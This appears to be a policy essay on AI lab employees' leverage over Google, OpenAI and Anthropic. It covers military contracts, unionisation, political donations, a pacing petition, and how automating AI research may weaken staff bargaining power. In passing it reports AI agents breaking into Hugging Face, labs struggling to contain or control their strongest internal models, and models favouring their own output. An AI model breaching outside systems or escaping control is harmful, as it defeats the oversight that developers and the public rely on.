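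Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms that Google could offer the Pentagon. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. They did not act on it before Google signed. Senior managers had assured Turner that Google would not sign at all.

Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported on 27 April that hundreds of Google's AI researchers had also signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. The letter had almost 600 signatures when news of the likely deal leaked and about a thousand by early May, according to one DeepMind researcher. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military.

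On the available evidence, Google's contract limits military use less than OpenAI's does. It states that the models are "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Fortune that this wording imposes no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, said Google also has to remove safety filters that block lawful government uses. OpenAI kept control of its filters. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its contract than was known of Google's, so unseen clauses could undermine OpenAI's assurances.

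About two months passed between OpenAI's agreement and Google's. Turner thinks he may have made the Pentagon more hesitant, but a large company can easily take two months over a classified contract. Employees had no obvious influence on the terms, since Google accepted weaker limits than OpenAI had obtained in March.

Google's employees had more success in 2018, when thousands signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it removed that promise from its public principles in February 2025. A former employee who had quit over Maven told Fortune that layoffs had since weakened the staff and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists people used to organize. Some employees had not heard of the 2026 letter. The 2018 victory also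 limited military AI less than it appeared to, because Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work.

### Resignations at Google

Turner resigned in June 2026, as did René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security at Google. Mayrhofer called the decision "unavoidable" in a letter to colleagues, according to TechRadar's *Google management has lost its moral compass*. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, publicly called the deal's restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

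Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, also resigned in October, in protest at Google's contracts with the Israeli and American governments. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal. Her resignation did not change the contracts. However, she published DeepMind's employment terms, which barred researchers for life from disparaging the company, and the company then moved to amend them. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits her with helping to force this reversal.

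Staff attributed the departures that hurt Google most that summer, such as Shazeer's and Jumper's, mainly to money and morale. Turner praised Dean for leaving but acknowledged that no public information connected his departure to the Pentagon. Turner's theory about a handful of stars was therefore never properly tested, because although Google lost several of the people it most needed, none of them is known to have offered to stay if it dropped the contract.

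### The union at DeepMind

Some of DeepMind's London staff tried to unionize, a slower method that does not depend on star employees. In early May, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to bargain with the union. Reports of the coming Pentagon deal had prompted the vote. According to TechBriefly's *DeepMind workers form union* (2026), workers called the US government "not a responsible partner" and cited its conflict with Anthropic as one reason.

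Only union members voted, so the 98% does not show how much support the union has among the 1,000 or so employees it wants to represent. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, lists their demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US Defense Department and the Israeli military;
- the return of the promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms;
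- an independent ethics oversight body;
- a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds.

The union also planned "research strikes", in which members would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks, as Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported on 20 May. After the talks went badly, the CWU and a second union, Unite, applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a CWU official told WIRED that Google's managers had treated the meetings as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith. Employees expected to vote within months.

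Winning the ballot would not give DeepMind employees a say over military contracts. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind's managers consider only pay, hours and holiday negotiable. British law largely supports the managers, because an employer that must recognize a union has to bargain over only those three subjects. The right to refuse a project may be the most attainable of the four demands, since it concerns an employee's own duties.

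A strike could still put pressure on Google. Liguori told Steinhorn that Gemini needs constant maintenance and that companies "cannot afford strikes". DeepMind has not laid anyone off in years because it is more worried about losing researchers. But *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers saw power moving from London to Google's California headquarters, which Google denies. If they are right, a strike by London staff will become less disruptive over time.

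### Compared with November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's staff defeated their board by threatening to move together to Microsoft. The 2026 protests lacked almost everything that made that threat effective.

| | OpenAI, November 2023 | OpenAI, early 2026 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of staff who signed | About 97% | About 2% | About 0.5% |
| Threat to leave together | Yes | No | No, but the union planned strikes |
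| Executives | Signed first and helped organize | Negotiated the contract | Approved the contract; Dean signed the court brief |
| Employer ready to take everyone | Microsoft | None | None |
| Opposing pressure | Three directors | A government that had just punished Anthropic | The same government, with rivals already signed up |

The Google figure is based on the roughly one thousand signatures on the letter to Pichai. It understates what those employees could have done, because a thousand resignations concentrated among AI researchers would have badly damaged Gemini. But the signers only asked Google to refuse. Executives could turn them down and expect nearly all of them to keep working, and most did.

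Employees who wanted to leave in 2026 had an alternative in Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms and was hiring quickly. That probably made it more appealing to principled objectors than Microsoft had been to OpenAI's staff in 2023. But Anthropic never publicly offered to hire everyone, and the government was trying to drive away its customers.

The government was also a far more dangerous opponent than OpenAI's directors. In 2023 OpenAI lost nothing by giving its employees what they wanted, and only the directors had to leave. In 2026 a company that sided with its employees risked being treated as Anthropic had been. Hegseth had at first claimed that military contractors must stop using Claude even outside their military work. Google sells cloud services to many businesses that also work for the government, so a similar order could have cost it much more than the Pentagon contract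 was worth. Employees would have had to threaten a comparable loss to outweigh that risk, and nobody organized such a threat.

Anthropic's researchers were in a different position, because their executives had already refused the Pentagon's terms. Curi reports that the researchers complicated the company's later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, but she does not say what they objected to or which terms they affected. They cannot be credited with Anthropic's original refusal, which its leaders defended as their own policy. But after the company had publicly suffered such serious consequences for its two limits, its executives would have found it hard to give them up without losing the trust of the staff who had supported them.

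## Have employees moved their companies toward regulation or a slower pace?

OpenAI's employees probably helped move their company toward supporting state AI laws in 2026. They also probably helped persuade its president to stop funding a political group that fought such laws. They have had less effect on the speed of development. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a petition about pacing, or deliberately limiting that speed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition within a day and continued developing AI.

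### The SB 1047 letter

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care that it did not contribute to a disaster, such as a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply.

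OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Anthropic asked for changes, and after Wiener made many of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk, whose company xAI would also have had to comply, supported it.

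On 9 September more than a hundred current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. Writing in a personal capacity, they told him that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain, and that companies could test for such dangers. Those still at OpenAI, Google or Meta were publicly contradicting their employer. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security.

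The signers had no leverage over Newsom, who would have lost nothing if a researcher resigned. He was hearing from companies, investors and members of Congress who wanted a veto. The signers also did not threaten their employers, and none of the three companies that opposed the bill changed its position. Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53 a year later, but by then he had advice from experts he had recruited after the veto, so it is hard to say whether the letter made any difference.

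### Brockman and Leading the Future

Employees had a better chance of influencing Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, because he depended on their work. In 2025 he and his wife, Anna, became early backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited money on American elections but may not give it to candidates or coordinate with them. According to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026), the group campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter rules for AI or a halt to new data centers. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) cites federal filings showing that the Brockmans had each given $12.5 million. Together that was half of the $50 million they had promised.

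Leading the Future's most prominent target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who ran for Congress in 2026. He had co-written the RAISE Act, his state's safety and reporting law for large AI developers. The super PAC spent about $8.2 million against him, while groups that favor such laws spent more than $19 million for him. He narrowly lost the June primary. The super PAC's organizers deny that they oppose all regulation and say they want federal rules but object to policies that would stifle innovation.

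OpenAI itself had given the group nothing, but some employees saw Brockman's donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that at a tense meeting in May, these employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to explain OpenAI's connection to the super PAC. Lehane had advised the super PAC's founders the year before.

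Kwon then showed employees a preview of a public statement on 1 June, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which drew on internal Slack messages. OpenAI published the statement that day as *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company said that it had never donated to a super PAC and did not direct Leading the Future, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It added that groups working on AI policy should not use "tactics like astroturfing", meaning fake grassroots campaigns.

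Some employees were pleased with the post. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, noted that they could now show it to congressional staff. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment, was also happy with it, although he disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC.

But OpenAI was less separate from the group than the post suggested. Nathan Leamer, who ran the affiliated advocacy group Build American AI, had told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his project's four funders. He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. Days after OpenAI's warning about astroturfing, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

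The discussion on Slack continued until 11 June and included a warning that researchers might leave for Anthropic. This was plausible because engineers had been far more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. Anthropic's staff also had no such quarrel with their leaders. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that Anthropic's employees and executives supported the same side in the elections.

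On 11 June Brockman wrote to OpenAI's staff that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He did not announce this publicly, and The New York Times did not report it until 30 September. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes the message from the Times.

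A warning that some people may leave is much weaker than the threat in the November 2023 letter, because nobody has to sign it or say how many will go. But the employees were also asking for much less. In 2023 the directors had to give up their seats and their choice of chief executive, while Brockman could satisfy his colleagues by keeping $25 million.

In July it emerged that seven employees had also given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who favor tighter safety rules. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, had contributed $200,000 of that. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that held companies accountable. Wolfe, who had welcomed OpenAI's June statement, gave $5,000. The donations came to less than 1% of the $25 million that Brockman withheld, so if employees' complaints did persuade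 him to withhold it, those complaints achieved far more than the donations.

### Did the staff change Brockman's mind?

Lovely's headline credits employees with forcing Brockman to back down, and Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. Brockman's message partly supports both accounts, because he said he regretted the effect on his colleagues. The timing also fits, since he wrote it within weeks of the meeting with Lehane.

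But Brockman's payment was late before that meeting. Leading the Future had told the Times in February that the second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, but it did not. The employee complaints that Transformer describes date from the weeks before June. Brockman also had his own doubts. Stan, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that he said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the super PAC's spending decisions.

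OpenAI was also under pressure from customers. By mid-June, organizers of a boycott called QuitGPT claimed that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), an article mainly about another $25 million gift from Brockman, to a super PAC supporting President Trump. People who pledged may not have cancelled, but OpenAI had already lost customers in March over its Pentagon contract.

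Brockman's doubts probably best explain the delay, and the staff's anger probably best explains why he told them in writing that he did not plan to pay. Employees may therefore have moved him from hesitating to deciding against it. Saying they forced him would be too strong, because there is no sign that OpenAI or its staff could have stopped him from spending his own money.

The decision was also easy to reverse. In late October, 鉅亨網 ran a headline about OpenAI's president giving $25 million to the anti-regulation camp (*OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*). It may refer to his earlier gift of the same size, but if he made a new payment, the employees' success lasted less than five months. Leading the Future could manage without him in any case, since the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had given it $50 million.

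### State laws in Illinois and California

OpenAI's own lobbying changed in the same period. It had disappointed some employees by supporting an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks, it dropped its support and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill requiring transparency from AI developers. It suggested that SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act could become the model for federal law, an approach Lehane called "reverse federalism". Later in the year OpenAI backed a California bill on independent audits, though only at the last moment, Curi reported.

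This was a real change for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, arguing in part that states should leave the matter to Congress. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped bring about the change. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged "a lot of debate inside OpenAI", but said that the speed of its technology's progress drove its positions.

People close to the companies gave Curi a less flattering explanation, that executives had concluded some regulation was inevitable and would rather shape it than keep resisting. OpenAI's hiring supports this. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that in September the company recruited three people, with both Republican and Democratic connections, to work on state policy. Many states are writing AI laws, which gives companies a reason to engage with regulation even without pressure from their researchers.

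The dates help a little to separate these explanations. OpenAI changed its position in Illinois soon after staff complained and before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the break-in can't have been the reason. Its support for the California bill apparently came after the break-in, when any AI company would have found it awkward to oppose outside audits. The case that employees influenced OpenAI is therefore stronger for Illinois than for California. Even for Illinois, nobody has published evidence that employees changed a particular executive's mind.

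If employees did move OpenAI, they may also have moved part of the industry's lobby. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after the legislature passed it, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against its co-author. A year earlier, the two groups had run a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override state ones. But Leading the Future still supported candidates who opposed strict regulation, and election spending may matter more than an endorsement that comes after the vote.

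### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They added that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Their only request, which thezvi prints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was for the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast automated AI development moves.

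The signers did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause". They wanted companies to be able to pause later, with a neutral party checking that everyone complied.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list, saved on the first day, with 1,134 names. The list had grown to 1,324 names by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Korbak and colleagues later put the number from OpenAI at 394. The researcher Andrew Trask compared each company's signatures on the first evening with the number of people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn.

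| Company | Share who signed | Signers, 28 July | Employees on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

LinkedIn may overstate the size of these companies. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in the spring, and by that count its 394 signers would be almost 9% of the staff rather than 4%. Both shares are well above the 2% who signed the February letter on military use. Signers were also more willing to be identified. On the first day, 24% withheld their names, compared with about half in February.

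Signing was probably less risky this time because many of the bosses had signed too. They included Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of its other founders; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn, also signed.

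In comments published with the list, signers expressed different views on slowing AI development. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous, but wanted a way to slow down in case it became so. Danny Sawyer, a Google researcher, feared that a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted any attempt to be well planned.

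Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the statement was "softpedaling". He thought engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of collapse would not begin by praising the better commutes it might bring. thezvi shared some of his frustration but defended the wording, arguing that a blunter text would have attracted fewer signers, and fewer senior ones.

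### What the endorsements cost

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition almost immediately, but it asked for something they had already supported publicly for seven weeks. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause development. Within days, a memo by OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organization that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

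Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the pacing petition's language and that he had already discussed pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Executives also took part in the November 2023 letter, but it was aimed at a board with power over them, while the petition was addressed to a government that had not yet been asked to impose anything on the companies.

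Despite the endorsement, OpenAI also signed an open letter, organized by Microsoft, against restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This position may conflict with pacing, because a government would find it hard to control the pace of development if capable models were freely available. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Altman as trying to take both sides of the debate.

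A simple game shows why the signers had a good reason to ask the government rather than their employers. Suppose two labs can each race or slow down, and each scores the outcome for itself. The first number in each cell is our lab's score and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival races | Rival slows |
|---|---|---|
| **Our lab races** | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **Our lab slows** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each lab scores higher by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and score 2, although both would score 3 if they both slowed down. If employees force only their own lab to slow down, its score falls to 0 and its rival takes the lead. Even if both labs promise to slow down, each can score 4 instead of 3 by breaking its promise while the other keeps it.

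Inspectors could change that. Suppose they catch a cheating lab with probability *d*, and a caught lab scores 0. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − *d*), which is less than 3 once *d* is above 25%. So the "technical and governance tools" the petitioners wanted could be imperfect and still deter cheating. In reality there are more than two labs, some of them in China, and the inspectors would need the power to punish.

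The game also suggests a stronger form of collective leverage that nobody tried. Employees of all the leading labs could have promised to stop training new models unless their employers agreed on mutual limits. The promise would have taken effect only once enough people at every lab had signed, so no employee would have had to act alone. But it would have cost the companies a great deal, and executives would probably not have signed it.

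The petition may still have made such action more feasible. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, commented that coordination becomes possible once everyone at the labs can see that everyone else thinks they need to slow down. Schulman, by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly for this reason. He also wanted the labs to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government got involved.

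On 3 September the lead sponsors of three state AI laws also called on all frontier labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a joint statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote that coordinated action of this kind was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Five weeks earlier, the employees had asked the government, rather than the companies, to act first.

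The petition's most visible influence was on vocabulary. The signers put Wang's term "pacing" in their title, the state legislators used it for their framework, and Anthropic's chief science officer put it in the title of a December post. People who would never have supported a "pause" could support pacing, which made it possible to discuss the subject inside companies that were racing.

There is no evidence that the petition slowed any lab's work. OpenAI paused model training that summer, but Altman attributed the pause to the Hugging Face break-in.

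### Staff fears and proposed limits

On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In tests, both companies had struggled to contain or control models far more powerful than those they sold. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others thought training should stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep the most capable future models for internal use only.

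The report relied on unnamed insiders and gave no figures, so "many" could mean dozens or thousands. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or withhold models, but that keeping a model inside the company did not make it safe.

Anthropic's point matters for what employees should ask for, because a company that stops releasing its best models can still use them to develop better ones. The petitioners had described rapid automated research as the danger. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI had raised a related worry in his comment on the petition, that rules limited to public models would push the most advanced capabilities into private systems that no outsider could examine.

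On 30 November, six days after the Axios report, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of it. A year earlier, Brockman was funding opponents of AI regulation.

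They adopted a measure Pachocki had suggested, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. His figures support the first objection, because successive versions of Claude Sonnet became more capable while predicting text about equally well. A limit based on perplexity would barely have distinguished between them. Kaplan also warned that such a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which improves a model in ways that perplexity does not capture.

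Employees may have influenced this proposal, since it came soon after news of their fears, and Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed the employees' petition. But both men are senior executives, and OpenAI had been calling for coordinated slowing since June. No group of employees is known to have demanded such limits or threatened to leave if companies didn't adopt them. By early December, no company had agreed to be bound by such limits.

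If rivals accepted the proposal, it would constrain OpenAI more than endorsing the petition did, because a company that reached a limit before its safeguards were ready would have to stop. But the limits depend on a mutual agreement, so OpenAI gives up nothing until its competitors do too. Employees' influence over pacing, if they have any, will be clearer when OpenAI has to choose between accepting a limit and building a model it wants.

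### Objections to employee influence

Curi reports that officials in Washington are frustrated with companies that oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another, and that they blame researchers for the unpredictability. A person close to the Trump administration told her that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company was no longer a leader on policy. A White House official disagreed, calling the company an incredible partner and pointing to a safety accord it had just signed with the president.

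The complaint is reasonable up to a point. If executives agree to terms that their researchers then reject, officials have to negotiate twice, as the Pentagon did with OpenAI in March. But a company can also benefit from having staff who would reject some terms. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that negotiators who are constrained at home can often get better terms, because the other side knows they can't concede. This works only if the other side knows about the constraint beforehand, and OpenAI's researchers have tended to object after the company has taken a position.

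OpenAI's managers also contributed to the inconsistency by supporting the Illinois liability shield and by signing the open-weights letter within days of endorsing the petition on pacing.

Critics can also object that the researchers are unelected. They are a small, highly paid group, many own shares whose value depends on the rules, and their preferences may differ from the public's. The same is true of Altman and Brockman, so removing the researchers' influence would shift power to the executives rather than to voters.

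It matters how employees exert their influence. Writing to a governor, signing a petition and donating to a campaign all leave the decision to officials or voters. Donations are the least equal of the three because few citizens could give as much as Cerón Uribe, who gave at least $428,000 to candidates and super PACs. People who objected on principle to Brockman's $25 million should be uneasy about that too.

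Threatening to stop work is harder to justify when the aim is a particular law. Anyone may refuse to build something they think is dangerous, whatever voters want. But if a few hundred people with scarce skills refused to work until Congress passed the bill they preferred, they would be using those skills to settle a public question. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines raised a similar concern when he signed the petition, warning that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI in a few hands.

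Employees have the strongest claim to be heard when they know something the public does not. Sneha Revanur, who founded the AI policy group Encode, told Fearn that the people building the technology have "the greatest visibility into current risks and capabilities". Outsiders can't check most of this knowledge, because it concerns models that only employees have used. In his comment on the petition, Wolfe wanted the pace of AI development to be decided democratically rather than by individual labs. He thought companies should first disclose more about how they train their most advanced models, how they use them internally and what safeguards they have.

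## Will the leverage last once AI does much of the research?

The leverage employees get from threatening to leave depends on how much their departure would hurt the lab. In November 2023, OpenAI could have lost almost all its expertise, which it could not own because it lay with its employees. A lab owns its models, however. If the models learn to do the research, the people who control them can let employees leave and still continue the work.

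If AI had been doing much of the research in 2023, OpenAI's board might have won. The directors could have told the staff to join Microsoft and had the company's models continue the work under Emmett Shear. They would not have needed the 747 employees who signed the letter, though they would still have needed Microsoft's computers.

How much leverage employees lose depends on the work they do. AI has already taken over some tasks, especially writing code. People still direct other tasks, such as choosing which problem to work on. Some decisions need a particular person's consent, regardless of who does the work.

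### Tasks AI already does

Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributions at Anthropic in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae (2026) reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures measure only code, which is one part of research. If an engineer used to spend half her time writing code and now spends none, she can at most double her output, however fast Claude writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described human review as the new constraint.

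Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's overall research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded each kind on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

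"Led" is the second-highest level, at which AI completes most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic's own model, Claude, assigned the grades, so a systematic error in its judgment would affect the whole estimate.

Outside evaluators from METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, studying internal data on models, computing and staffing and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main measure, Anthropic's capability index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025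 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other labs' models gave 1.4.

METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers can't fully check this estimate. Tadepalli thinks 80% is too high. He argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power to test their extra ideas, and that this computing power deserves part of the credit. He calculates that AI's share is below half. If he is right, some of the bargaining power that employees lose may go to the companies that supply the chips and data centers.

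Faster progress doesn't show that Anthropic could do without its staff. If a researcher gets twice as much done with Claude's help, the company loses twice as much work when she leaves, unless Claude can continue without her. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, proposes counting AI research as fully automated when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. No lab is known to have fired all its technical staff, but a mass resignation would have the same effect, so her definition is much more relevant to leverage than faster progress is. She notes that in every major sector of the economy, removing all the people has always stopped production entirely.

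### Tasks people still direct

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool from October 2025 to April 2026. Users typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a user knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Most of these users were presumably not training frontier models, but if the pattern holds inside the labs, the best researchers gain more from AI than their colleagues do.

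AI is also getting better at directing research. The Next Web describes an internal Anthropic test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choices matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts at choosing experiments. It used eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model or expert proposed an experiment, an AI coding agent ran it and reported the result, and the cycle repeated for up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. The coding agent was the same for everyone, which separated the choice of experiments from programming skill. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task,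 and the models were measured against the best attempt.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

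The tasks suited the models in some respects. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, so they did not test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving. Each task also came with a quick, reliable score, which researchers at a frontier lab often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. That drop could be due to chance, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had been able to see their scores. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the human submissions, so the tasks may not have called for invention.

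Epoch AI (2026) found larger gaps in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The research group gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias would matter a great deal if a lab's staff walked out, because its models would then review one another's research.

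Epoch's work differs from training a frontier model, and Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks were much smaller than a lab's real experiments. But together the two studies suggest that AI can already run a well-defined investigation better than most experts, and that people still need to decide what to investigate and whether to believe the answer.

### Decisions that need consent

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release whether people or AI trained the model. Its power comes from the company's agreement with California's attorney general, so automation does not directly reduce that power. If employees can no longer threaten to stop the research, a committee like this may even find it easier to insist on an unpopular delay.

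Most employees have no such right. An engineer may control access to a model's weights, and a safety researcher may have to approve a test report, but a manager can usually give either job to someone more willing to comply. DeepMind's union wants its members to have the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. That would protect a member who refuses, but it would limit Google only if Google couldn't get the work done without her. A right to consent therefore provides lasting leverage mainly when a law or contract gives it to people the chief executive can't replace.

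### If half the staff leave

Employees' leverage depends heavily on whether AI can take over the tasks of those who leave. Suppose 600 researchers and a fixed amount of AI together finish 100 projects a year, and every project needs some work from both the researchers and the AI. Then 300 of the researchers resign.

If AI can do the departing employees' tasks as well as it does its own, the lab can spread its remaining people and AI over all the work. If AI was doing a share *a* of the work, losing half the people then reduces output by a fraction (1 − *a*)/2. If AI cannot do those tasks and the remaining staff are already busy, they can finish their part of only half as many projects. AI is then idle half the time, and output falls by half however large AI's share was.

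| Share of the work AI does | Output lost if AI can take over | Output lost if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 75% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 50% |

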